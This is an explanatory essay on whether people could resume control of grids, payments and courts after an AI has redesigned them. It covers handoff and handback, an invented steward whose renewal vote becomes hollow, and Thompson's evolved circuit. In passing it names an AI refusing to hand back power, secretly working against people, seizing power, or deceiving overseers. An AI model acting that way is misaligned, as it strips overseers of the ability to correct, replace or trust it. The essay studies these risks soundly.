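# Could humans take back systems that an AI has redesigned? Complexity as a barrier to resuming control

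## What it would mean to take back control from an AI

Handback is the return of decision-making and day-to-day operation from AI systems to people. It follows a handoff, in which people gave those systems trust, decision-making power, or both. Much of the argument about handback concerns whether the AI would give up control. Another question is whether people could run a power grid, a payment network or a body of law after an AI had spent years redesigning it.

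In an imaginary city, the council put an AI in charge of electricity, payments and the lower courts thirty years ago, and the AI has since rebuilt all three. The grid balances itself through millions of small adjustments a second among batteries, boilers and parked cars. Payments clear through agreements that the AI rewrites overnight. The courts apply a code far too long for any lawyer to read, and most residents think they are fairer than the old courts. The residents then vote narrowly to have people run these systems again, and the AI accepts the result. When the new head of the electricity department, a good engineer, sits down in the control room on Monday, it is not obvious what she should do.

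### Handing off trust and handing off decisions

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026). Handing off trust means letting an AI get into a position where it could seriously harm you, and relying on it not to. Handing off decisions means letting the AI decide, including when a person still signs off but in practice approves whatever the AI recommends. His analogy is a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier.

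Both kinds of handoff vary in scale. A programmer hands off a little trust when she accepts AI-written code in which she could not spot a planted vulnerability. Kokotajlo uses the terms without qualification only for the large versions, where AIs could plausibly take over the world if they tried, or where they in fact steer society. One reader of his draft found trust-handoff hard to define, because a company's employees could wreck the company if they all decided to, yet nobody describes the shareholders as having handed off trust to them. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and said it left him somewhat dissatisfied with his own terms.

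The split is still useful for handback, because the city's vote reverses one of the two kinds more fully than the other. Once people give the orders, the decisions are theirs again. But if they give those orders through switches, contracts and statutes that the AI designed and no person understands, they still rely on the AI. Rosenberg (1980), in the MIT master's thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, argued more generally that people have to take on trust the systems they cannot comprehend.

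Handoffs also vary in scale (a team, a company, a government, everyone), the scope of the decisions, how capable the AIs are, who knows about the arrangement, and how easily people could undo it. This reversibility depends as much on what the AI has built since the handoff as on legal terms and off switches.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A fair objection to the vote is that, by this definition, the residents already controlled their electricity supply without running the grid, provided the AI delivered what they asked for and they could change what they asked for. But the definition also includes re-setting goals, and the residents have just set a new one, to run the city themselves, which they may not be able to achieve. The paper also treats control as something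 people can hold at one level and lack at another, so handback could be partial. People might take back tariffs and investment and leave the millisecond switching to machines.

### Four obstacles to handback

The AI might refuse to hand back control. Chin and colleagues note that most discussion of losing control to AI focuses on this case, but the essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* lists reasons why AIs might hand back power voluntarily. They might conclude that the handoff was a mistake by human standards, or they might have finished a limited job. Going further might require them to become more capable than they could be while still making themselves trustworthy. They might even know that they have the wrong values and be honest enough to act on that knowledge.

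The institutions that would take back control might no longer exist. A city with no electricity department, judges or court clerks would have nobody to take over their work from an AI. The same essay says handback is likely enough that people should not dismantle their decision-making institutions during a handoff.

People might have lost the skills to run the system themselves. A commenter on the essay objected that institutions can survive on paper while the people in them lose their competence, and that reviewing an AI's proposals does not exercise the ability to produce one. *proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes testing whether the institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. It describes an invented exercise at a petrochemical plant where an AI has tuned a distillation column for three years. The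 operators assume they can stabilise the column by hand in 15 to 30 minutes, but it takes them considerably longer. One junior operator has never run it with the optimiser off and has only seen this done in training slides. The post recommends regular drills.

Or the systems might be illegible, meaning that even competent people cannot understand them well enough to take them over. The petrochemical example shows how this differs from skill loss. Drills make sense there because the operators still have ordinary control screens, hardwired alarms, emergency stops and cause-and-effect charts underneath the AI. People designed the column, and the AI only tunes it. If the AI had designed the column too, there might be no manual mode to practise.

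Suppose the city has dealt with every other obstacle. The AI steps down willingly, the departments have kept their staff, and the engineering schools have kept up their standards. The head of electricity is as good as any engineer of thirty years ago. She may still be unable to take back control, and a much smaller case suggests why.

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a machine. Group A had written it, and group B had to extend it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. Group B had the full annotated code, extensive written design discussion and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that made no use of facilities the documentation discussed at length, and these additions would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the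 design. Group A spotted the problems instantly and offered simple fixes. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure useless.

Group B lacked what Naur called the theory of the program: a grasp of how each part corresponds to something in the world, why it is the way it is, and how the program can be changed to meet new demands. Nothing in the story suggests that the group's skills had decayed. Naur thought that people hold this knowledge and cannot convey it in documents. His evidence is thin, just two cases that he or people he knew had experienced, yet he concluded that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". For the more realistic case, where the newcomers know at least something of what the original team knew, he said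 only that revival is costly and may produce a theory that does not match the program, which is still reason for the city to worry.

In the city, the AI holds the theory, so voting to retire it is like dissolving the programming team. A willing AI could stay on to teach. This would follow Naur's recommendation that newcomers work closely with those who already have the theory. But while a few programmers could understand group A's theory, a superintelligent AI's theory of a grid might be too complex for any number of people to understand, even with the AI's help.

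### Stopping, operating, repairing, changing, replacing

"Taking back control" covers at least five activities, and they need very different amounts of understanding.

Stopping a system requires authority and a means of shutting it down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep that authority but have no acceptable way to continue essential services after a shutdown.

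Operating a system can take less understanding than modifying it. In Rosenberg's example, an airline booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it but opaque to the analyst who has to modify it. She argued that incomprehensibility depends on who is asking and for what purpose, rather than on the system alone. Naur made a related point about what he called dead programs. A program dies, in his sense, when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It can still run and produce useful results, and the problem shows only when somebody wants to change it. If the AI leaves behind automation that works without it, the head of electricity might be able to keep the power on for quite a while without changing anything.

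Repair is harder, unless it only means replacing a broken part with an identical one. Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who had worked on it since the design stage found faults using little more than their own knowledge and the annotated code. Programmers at the customers' sites, who had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, regularly got stuck on problems that the original group solved easily.

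Changing a system is the most demanding of the five, because the operator has to know what else the change will affect. It is also hard to avoid for long, because demand grows, equipment wears out, and the council passes new laws.

Replacing a system requires understanding the job it does, but much less understanding of how the old system works. Naur preferred replacing a program to reviving it. He advised discarding the program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which should cost no more and possibly less. This is probably the best answer to the claim that complexity could trap people, since the residents don't need to understand the AI's grid if they can build their own. But they would need electricity in the meantime. Over thirty years, the rest of the city will also have come to depend on things the old grid does that nobody listed as part of its job, and the residents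 would need some understanding of the old grid to find them.

### Legible to whom, and with what help

A system is legible if trained people, working together and using the available documents, can understand it well enough to predict its behavior, repair it and change it. It is operable if people can run it within human limits of speed, number and precision.

People may understand a system and still be unable to operate it. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made this point in 1960, and a Eurozine essay on the long history of "black box" software retells his argument. Wiener thought people might eventually understand any machine they build, but perhaps not within the time the machine takes to act, so their criticism may come long after it could matter. The engineers might understand every rule in the city's grid and still be unable to make a million adjustments a second. Rosenberg's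 clerks, by contrast, can run a system that they could not repair.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "legibility" more narrowly, to mean that people can follow an AI agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, not merely reconstruct what the agent did. A clear account of why the AI made each decision would help the city's engineers a good deal, but they would still need to understand the grid itself. Good records also don't ensure that people will still be able to read them. *The Khipu Problem* (2026), named after the knotted cords on which the Incas kept records, describes institutions that preserve the record while the practice of reading it decays.

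The definition refers to people working together because most of the modern world would fail a standard that required one person to understand it. According to Eurozine, the novelist Stanisław Lem wrote in 1964 that no one person understands all the machinery of industrial society and that only society as a whole has the knowledge. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) makes the same point about AI. A vastly complex system might take several kinds of expert to decipher, but so do large programs and living organisms, which people generally regard as comprehensible. This is a good reply to anyone who takes one engineer's confusion as proof that a system can't be understood, but it works best where experts can divide the system among themselves. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky observed in 1967 that programmers often cannot foresee how the processes they write will interact, and that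 when several of them work on one program, none may understand the whole. If a system's behavior depends mostly on such interactions, adding experts may not add much understanding.

A group's understanding of a system can also shrink until only one person has it. According to Eurozine, Scotland's largest telescope, at St Andrews, depends largely on a retired computer scientist who learned its layers of modification in his spare time. The documentation is fragmentary and scattered.

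People might take back control unaided, or with help from AIs weaker than the one they are replacing. Engineers already rely on software for things they cannot check by hand. Programs have laid out microchips since the 1970s, and other programs verify the layouts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves open whether tools could interpret for people the traces that AI agents leave in environments they have shaped themselves. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that such tools may become new black boxes. Eurozine describes a 2016 program that identified birds in photographs and gave reasons, such as a yellow body and a black cheek patch. One system picked the species, and a second system, given the name, chose a description that people would accept. The reasons had nothing to do with how the first system had reached its answer, so people who relied on explanations like these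 to repair a system would be worse off than if they had none.

The handback is also incomplete if people need help from weaker AIs, because they would again be relying on machines. Whether that matters depends on why the residents voted as they did. If they distrusted one particular AI, simpler assistants that they can test may be enough.

### Where the idea comes from

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to incomprehensible programs. In passages quoted by Eurozine, he wrote that teams build large systems over many years, and that by the time such a system comes into use, most of its programmers have moved on and no person or small team understands it. He argued that nobody can then know the criteria behind the system's decisions, and that such systems can "only grow" because nobody dares to alter them when any substantial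 change is likely to break the whole system, perhaps for good.

Weizenbaum's warning was too gloomy as a forecast about software in general. Programmers now routinely change programs vastly larger than those of 1976. Naur's account suggests they can do so because those programs still have teams who understand them, whereas Weizenbaum was describing programs whose teams had left. His warning does apply to the city, because a handback removes the AI, which was the only party that understood the system.

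A darker version reached a wide audience through *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without surrendering power or losing it in a revolt. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make intelligently, and people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

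Joy showed Kaczynski's passage to a friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis, along with Kurzweil's picture of people merging with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That hardly rebuts Kaczynski, who described people losing control gradually. The weaker step in his argument is the assumption that society simply becomes more complex, as if nobody chose it. He did not ask whether the machines could keep the systems they run simple enough to hand back. That choice becomes central when the AI is a well-meaning steward whose mandate comes up for renewal, and this version of the argument has its own critics.

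## A superintelligent steward whose mandate comes up for renewal

Humans could give a steward, a superintelligent and well-intentioned AI, a ten-year mandate to run much of civilisation, which would lapse unless voters renewed it. This seems like a sensible precaution. Nobody would have to decide now whether machines should govern permanently, a steward that did badly would lose its mandate, and its good intentions would lead it to give up power without resisting.

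The renewal vote works as a precaution only if voters can refuse without serious harm to themselves. Arguably, after a few terms they could not, even if the steward had never lied to them and every engineer and judge in the country had kept up their skills.

### How a good steward could become irreplaceable

The argument has five steps.

1. People can only build and maintain what they can understand, and this limits their designs. Engineers keep parts separate, leave wide margins and avoid interactions they cannot trace, so some designs that would work better are out of their reach. The performance they give up to keep a system legible is its legibility cost.
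2. A steward that voters judge on results has no reason to pay that cost. Voters notice cheaper electricity and faster trials. They are less likely to notice that no engineer could draw a diagram of the new grid.
3. The redesigned systems come to depend on one another, and the steward retires the old ones. The grid uses the payment network to settle accounts with millions of batteries, and the courts use the payment network's records as evidence. Keeping the old versions ready as well would cost a lot and, year after year, would seem pointless.
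4. Skilled people can neither run the new systems nor replace them before serious harm occurs.
5. Refusing to renew the mandate is therefore no longer a usable option. Voters still have the right to refuse, and the steward would respect their decision, but the decision would be ruinous.

This is mostly an empirical question. Engineers could estimate how much worse legible designs are by comparing designs that people can follow with designs that a machine has optimised freely, and the difference might be small. People build in modules partly because they cannot think about everything at once, but modules are also easier to test and replace, which a superintelligence might value too. If legible designs are nearly as good as the best ones, the steward loses little by keeping to them, and the argument is weak.

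Whether the systems interlock and whether the old ones disappear are also empirical questions, and the answers will differ from one system to another. The text of a repealed statute survives in libraries, but a demolished power station would have to be rebuilt. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power, suggests that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. That forecast is about markets, but a steward with a budget could produce the same result.

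The fourth step compares how long people need to get something simpler working with how long they can do without the thing it replaces. A city can probably wait months for a civil judgment, but a hospital cannot wait that long for electricity. This step seems the most doubtful of the five, because a willing steward could keep the old system running while people build the new one.

The claim about what the steward will do depends on the terms of the mandate. An agent that gains only from results will tend to sacrifice whatever voters don't count as a result, but voters could count other things. The mandate might include a legibility requirement, which would oblige the steward to document, explain or structure its systems so that outsiders could take them over. Or it might include a complexity limit, which would restrict the design itself, for example its number of parts or links. People can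 change a mandate much more easily than the facts of engineering, so the natural way to block the argument is to change the mandate.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, describes a similar chain, in which AI gains authority over important matters, people lose meaningful agency, and finally they lose any realistic way of restoring it. The Sienickis insist that each step needs its own argument. Delegation alone does not lead to the last step, they point out, because people may keep their decision rights, their replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the steward's case, people keep their decision rights but, the argument goes, lose their replacement options. Nobody has tested the whole argument, or could without a steward, so the evidence has to come from the separate steps.

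### An invented election

The numbers in this example are made up. Score the welfare that people would have under established human rule as 100 for each ten-year term. Let S be the score under the steward, and let C be the one-off cost of handback, in the same units. Voters who look one term ahead refuse renewal only if the steward's rule is worse than human rule by more than the cost of handback:

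100 − S > C

At the first election, the old grid is still standing, and the transition back to human control would lose voters 5 points. A steward that scores 60, against 100 for human rule, is voted out because replacing it would gain them 40 points. Two terms later, the transition would lose them 60 points, so a steward with the same score wins. Newspapers report that the public has endorsed it again, but it won only because replacing it had become more harmful than keeping it.

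Suppose an observer initially thinks the steward's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 150, which gives it a one in three chance of beating human rule. She then hears that the voters have renewed its mandate. How much this tells her about the score depends on how much would be lost by handing control back to humans.

| Cost of handback | Lowest score that still wins renewal | Result for a steward that scores 60 | Chance that a renewed steward beats human rule |
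|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | Refused | 91% |
| 30 | 70 | Refused | 63% |
| 60 | 40 | Renewed | 45% |

When handback would cause little loss, renewal is good evidence that the steward is doing better than people would. When handback would cause a loss of 60, renewal lets the observer rule out only the very worst stewards, and it is more likely than not that people would do better.

The ballot could have two questions, one on how well the steward is doing and one on whether people should take over. That would restore the observer's information but not the voters' leverage, because they could no longer back a bad rating with a credible threat to take over. A steward that shares the voters' values might correct itself anyway, but one whose values differ somewhat could, without deceiving anyone, continue in a direction they dislike.

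Voters could also end up here without making an obvious mistake. Suppose the steward scores 120 at the first election, when a handback would lose 5 points, and 110 at the second, when it would lose 30. On these numbers, renewal is the right choice both times. By the third election, the steward's score has dropped to 60, but a handback would now lose 60 points, so voters can no longer refuse renewal without a large loss.

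The trap need not be permanent, though, because the loss from handback occurs once, while bad rule continues. Voters who looked two terms ahead would compare a loss of 80 under the steward with a loss of 60 from handback, and they would refuse to renew the mandate. Handback breaks even after fifteen years. A permanent trap needs something more, such as a handback loss that keeps rising or that falls mainly on people who will not live to enjoy the benefits. If the average loss of 60 includes many deaths in the first winter, people may also refuse to accept it, however long they expect the benefits to last.

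The same numbers limit how much welfare voters should give up to keep systems legible. Suppose that rules could hold the loss from a handback to 5 points instead of 60. For voters patient enough to accept a loss of 60 to escape a bad steward, the rules would prevent at most 55 points of loss, and only if the steward turned bad. If the chance of that is one in ten, the rules are worth up to 5.5 points, or just under 2 points a term over three terms. A city that gave up a tenth of its welfare every term for legibility would lose more than it could expect to gain. This estimate leaves out any value that people place on governing themselves and the possibility that a steward behaves better when voters can really dismiss it.

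### Entanglement without a steward

Some of the clearest warnings about dependence on AI don't involve a steward. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes companies that let AI make their decisions because competitors who do so are outpacing them. Once AI sets the pace, they need more of it to keep up. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the end point "irreversible entanglement", a state in which nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse.

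Hendrycks and his co-authors describe several obstacles: people lose the skills to take command again, business moves faster than they can understand, and switching the AI off would cut off their livelihoods. They compare this with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense damage. But engineers understand today's power grids well enough to run them. People can therefore be unable to do without a system that is well understood, so the comparison lends little support to the claim that complexity is what keeps them from resuming control.

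Some drawbacks of handback would also remain even if the systems were simple and well documented. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country which removed AI from its armed forces would be at the mercy of countries that had not. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo gives the example of the United States and China, which might not trust each other's leaders to respect their sovereignty permanently but might trust suitably designed AIs to enforce an agreement to do so. If the steward were one of those AIs, refusing to renew its mandate could also end the agreement.

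Kulveit and colleagues come closer to an argument from complexity. They expect human oversight of AI labour to fail because the work will be "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee", citing the AI researcher Paul Christiano. They imagine financial markets that move too quickly for people to take part, and laws that suit machines better than the citizens who have to obey them. Officials might still review the AIs' decisions, but they might need more AI to do it. These predictions are plausible, but they aren't based on measurements of how much complexity people can handle.

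Their story also depends on competition. A company that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that does not, so no company can stay legible for long. A steward with a monopoly on running a country has no such rival at home. It could stay legible at an expense that would bankrupt a private firm, which makes its version of the trap easier to avoid. Competition could still come from abroad, if neighbouring countries had stewards that ignored legibility and grew faster as a result.

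Kulveit and colleagues help explain why it would matter if renewal became a formality. In their account, economies and governments have served people partly because voters and consumers demanded it, and partly because those systems could not function without human work, taxes and soldiers. A steward that can do all the work itself does not need people in this way. The vote would then be one of the few ways left to hold the steward to people's interests, and it would be weak if nobody dared to use it.

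### Whether to keep a way back

People who discuss handing power to AIs disagree about how much effort to spend on being able to take it back. The essayist who thinks a return of power to humans is likely enough that people should keep their institutions also favours a steward that stays at roughly human intelligence, allows only moderate industrial growth, and avoids pushing society far outside familiar conditions. Its job would be limited to tasks such as ending the period of greatest danger from AI, preventing coups, and protecting people from manipulation while they work out what they want.

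The essayist urges this caution because people may be unable to ensure that an AI's good values hold up under unfamiliar conditions, not because of complexity. But the same restrictions would also slow the redesign of everything else, because a steward of roughly human intelligence would find it harder to build a grid that no human could understand. Such a steward would not be superintelligent, so the proposal avoids the problem mainly by choosing a different steward. People might not stick to that choice as problems that a more capable AI could solve pile up.

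Kokotajlo expects those in charge of AI programmes to hand off trust too early, while the AIs are still dangerous, and to hand off decisions too late, keeping people in the loop long after they mostly get in the way. He says he is not confident of this. The delay worries him, but it might also have a benefit he does not discuss. If a person has to examine each change to the grid, the AI can only make changes that a person can examine. That benefit is lost once the person signs whatever appears on the screen without examining it.

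He gives a reason for his own doubts with the example of a non-profit board choosing a chief executive. A candidate might be completely honest and willing to leave when told to, yet have a different attitude to risk and take the organisation in a direction the board never wanted. The board would be right to hesitate. Voters might want to dismiss a well-intentioned steward for the same reason. But a board can dismiss its chief executive because someone else can do the job.

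*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further in favour of handoff. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs under that pseudonym, thinks people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on ethics, once there is good evidence that those AIs are aligned, coherent and capable. He argues that, on several plausible views, the quality of society's decisions matters more than who makes them. People already elect representatives instead of deciding everything themselves, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments to develop. He compares giving people a veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

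Even if voting is valuable only for its results, as he thinks, one useful result is the removal of a bad government. If handback has become so difficult that an election can't achieve this, the election has lost much of its value on his own view. He therefore has as much reason as any democrat to care whether people could take over.

Bentham's Bulldog says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. This would preserve people's right to take back control, but it wouldn't give them the ability to run systems such as a power grid. His conditions for a handoff include that the AIs remain willing to revise their values and have already proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. None of his conditions concerns whether people could run what the AIs go on to build.

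He also asks why it should be riskier to give AIs power that might later pass to people than to leave people with power that might later pass to AIs. One reason is complexity: a superintelligence could presumably learn to run anything people have built, but people might be unable to run what it has built. If so, people who wait can still hand over power later, but they may be unable to reverse a handoff. He could rightly reply that waiting is also dangerous, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. That is a reason to act sooner, but people could do so while still insisting on systems they can take back.

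Perhaps people should deliberately give up the ability to take back control. A podcast from Forethought, the research organisation where Adelstein was a visiting scholar, raises the question of whether handoff should be reversible or whether people should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Someone who fears that frightened voters will dismiss a good steward might want the same protection. But Odysseus gave the order himself and knew when the danger would be over, whereas people could lose the ability to take back control as a side effect of cheaper electricity, without anyone having proposed it.

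### Nobody understands the economy either

Lem wrote that no one person understands industrial society, and the same is true of a market economy. People run it anyway. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic explanation in 1945, which is that prices let people who each know only their own circumstances adjust to one another. If people can manage that much complexity, perhaps they could manage a steward's systems too.

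One reply is that a market economy has been made up of jobs that people can do. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of buying a coffee, which depends on farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers, baristas and countless others. None of them understands the entire supply chain, but each does a job that a person can learn, so someone else can step in when one of them leaves. After the steward leaves, there may be no such jobs to fill, because no person could make the million adjustments a second that the steward made.

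This is a good reply if the steward's systems have no parts small enough for a person to manage, but they might have some. A steward could organise a grid like a market, with many small agents that each follow a simple rule, and people or ordinary software could then take over the agents one at a time. In that case, Hayek's point would be a reason to expect an easier handback. Handback would be harder if the agents had replaced prices with messages too complex for a person to read. So people may be able to take over even a very large system if they can still divide the work.

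*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay from the blog Working Through AI, offers a more ambitious version, in which people stay in charge of an economy they could never run themselves. Its main character, Alice, heads a company whose AI research she can't understand. Her assistant, Bob, is a copy of the company's superintelligent AI. He spends the night preparing models and demonstrations so that in the morning she can make decisions about things she understands. For instance, she knows that one team is building a data centre under a mountain range and what it is for, though she wouldn't understand the equipment inside. The essay compares her to a consumer, who can't make the products she uses but can often tell when they don't work.

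This could be a good way to direct a steward, but it would not help people do without one. Consumers have power over a manufacturer largely because they can buy from another, and there may be no other steward. Alice's position is also weak because the story takes place after people have lost the ability to force AIs to do anything against their will. A human liaison officer questions Bob every day, but by the essay's own account the officer could never catch an AI that meant to deceive him, and other AIs would have to do it. Anyone comfortable with that arrangement has decided that handback is unnecessary, which doesn't mean that it is possible.

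### The steward could simplify things

A well-intentioned superintelligence should be able to design a simpler grid if voters ask for one. It would probably design it better than any human engineer, and it would know exactly what the old grid does. This seems to me the obvious solution, but it depends on three things going well.

Replacing the steward's systems with ones people can run takes time. The steward might design a simple grid in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make the transformers, lay the cables and train the crews. If voters refuse renewal in June and the mandate ends in December, six months will not be enough. The law could instead allow ten years for the handover, with the steward running the old system until the new one is ready. The steward would in effect serve another term, though it would spend that term preparing to leave. The longer handover would also weaken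 the claim that people cannot replace the systems before serious harm occurs.

It also has drawbacks, some of which may be permanent. Over thirty years, factories and homes will have come to depend on very cheap and reliable electricity. If the best grid that people can run delivers less, residents will be poorer than they were under the steward, even after a flawless handback. Voters should therefore compare the steward's rule with human rule using simple systems in a city that has outgrown them, rather than with life before the steward. For some tasks, there may be no design simple enough for people to run that works at the scale the city now needs, so the steward would have none to hand over.

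Then people have to check the result. If they refused renewal because they no longer trusted the steward, they will not want to take its word that the new grid is as simple as it looks. They need explanations they can verify themselves, and it is an open question how far an AI can provide such explanations for work beyond any human expert.

All of this would be easier if the steward kept a fallback, a simpler way of running each system, ready from its first term onwards. The fallback would have to work in whatever conditions exist when the steward leaves, which could be the middle of a winter storm. Whether a well-intentioned steward would maintain one without being told depends on what it wants for people. If it wants them to be as well off as possible, it may regard a backup power grid that sits idle as a waste of their money, but if it wants them to remain free to dismiss it, it will build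 one. Voters who care about that freedom would be wise to require a fallback in the mandate.

### Weaker AIs could take over

After dismissing the steward, people could give its work to less capable AIs that are easier to control. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends relying on weaker AIs from the start, ones only a little above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy. Such AIs are less likely to be secretly working against people, and they would find it harder to seize power if they were. People could correct them, and would keep the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth.

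The post concentrates on a rushed handoff of work on AI risk, which it regards as very dangerous in itself, so its advice may not carry over to grids and courts. But it does suggest that AIs about as capable as the best human experts could replace the steward. Redwood Research suggests that these AIs might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, they could do ten years of study in four months. If the problem with the steward's grid is that there is too much to read, this speed would help a great deal. It would help much less with the kind of interactions that Minsky described, which a fast expert might find just as hard to foresee as a slow one would.

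The city would still rely on machines. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar shift of dependence in politics. Suppose AI takes most people's jobs and the state supports them with the proceeds. This replaces their lost income, but they now depend on the state for their living, and the state no longer needs their taxes.

This kind of dependence would be much safer for the city than relying on a single irreplaceable steward, because the city could buy its AIs from several makers, test them for known faults, and replace any that failed. Handback in the invented election would be easier. The danger is that the new AIs would also start improving the systems. Redwood Research expects human labour to become uncompetitive soon after people begin to defer fully to AIs, and expects the first of these AIs to help decide whether to build more capable ones. Without limits on redesign, the city could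 have another irreplaceable steward within a few terms.

Before an election, the voters could test the idea by having the weaker AIs run one district for a month while the steward stayed out of it. In that time, the city would break something for them to repair and pass a new tariff for them to put into effect.

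## Circuits designed without regard for human understanding

The argument about the steward starts from the claim that people can only build what they can understand, so some better designs are out of their reach. Electronics is a good place to check this because engineers have let algorithms design circuits since the 1990s, and a circuit is small enough to take apart afterwards. The algorithms search for whatever scores well on a test, and the score rarely depends on whether an engineer could follow the layout.

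### A circuit that tells two tones apart

The best-known of these circuits comes from Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex, who described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose small logic cells a computer can rewire in an instant. He wanted the circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. This would be trivial with a clock or a few external components, but he allowed neither and limited the circuit to a hundred cells in one corner of the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but the periods of the tones are about 100,000 times longer.

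A string of 1,800 bits set the function and wiring of the 100 cells, and Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, fed the chip ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. The next generation consisted of the best string and 49 offspring, mostly of high scorers. Some offspring combined two parents, and a few of their bits flipped at random. The computer then tested the new generation in the same way.

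The best of the first fifty circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

He wrote that some of the waveforms along the way would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Engineers treat the chip's cells as logic gates, which output either a one or a zero. But a gate is made of a few transistors with high amplification, and it behaves like a gate only if the designer follows rules about timing and feedback. The algorithm had no such rules, so it could use anything the transistors did.

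To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson froze their outputs at constant values and checked whether performance dropped. Only 32 cells were necessary. Several of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. One had an output connected to nothing, yet freezing it badly degraded the circuit. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

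The circuit also depended on conditions that the task did not specify. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C range of temperatures that occurred during the run, but its output began to flicker when Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Moving the design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same model. These losses were modest, and another hundred generations restored perfect performance in the new position. But an engineer who inherited the circuit with a complete wiring diagram would have had no warning of any of this, and might well have removed the disconnected cells.

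Thompson explained why no person would have designed the circuit. An engineer working on paper would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it, at every stage of the work. Engineers avoid this by breaking a system into parts they can understand, restricting how the parts interact, and then repeating the process at a larger scale. His explanation supports the first step of the argument about the steward, but it doesn't show how much the restrictions reduce performance. Thompson thought his circuit used significantly less silicon than a human design would have needed, but he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong.

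### What people later worked out

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to explain as much of the circuit as they could. They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate, which worked better than one might expect. They found that when the input goes high, all the feedback loops in the main part of the circuit shut down within 20 nanoseconds. The output changes only after the input drops again, and it settles on the right answer within 200 nanoseconds.

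The circuit responds correctly to the length of a pulse during which nothing in it seems to happen. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They brought out signals from each loop and saw no activity, and a detector they built for extremely brief pulses found none. A computer simulation never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate small chips. They also traced the circuit's ancestry to the first version that responded to frequency at all, and found that its logic diagram was identical to that of its predecessor, which did not respond. In the end they could only guess that some stray capacitance on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

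They did explain most of the rest, including, in detail, how the circuit turns this tiny effect into a clean output. They also accounted for the disconnected cells, which lie on or next to the path of some delicately timed signals and alter those signals' delays. And because every pulse resets the whole circuit to a known state, they could say that it was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after months of normal service.

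That last finding is encouraging for anyone who has to take over a strange design, because the researchers could vouch for the circuit's long-term behaviour without knowing how its central mechanism worked. However, they could not have repaired or redesigned that mechanism. This hardly matters for a tone detector, because a student could build a replacement that uses a clock. It would matter for the city's grid, whose job is too complex to describe in one sentence.

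A single odd circuit is also weak evidence of what non-human designers tend to produce. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports mixed evidence. Layzell and another colleague, Jon Bird, evolved a set of oscillators and found that even those that followed the experiment's rules were often hard to analyze. But Jason Lohn, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, pointed out that several algorithms had produced designs that other inventors had already patented. A search that does not draw on human ideas therefore sometimes arrives at one. Much may depend on the building blocks. An algorithm that joins standard components in a simulator can exploit only the effects that people have included in the simulator, whereas Thompson's algorithm worked directly on silicon.

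### Two watchmakers

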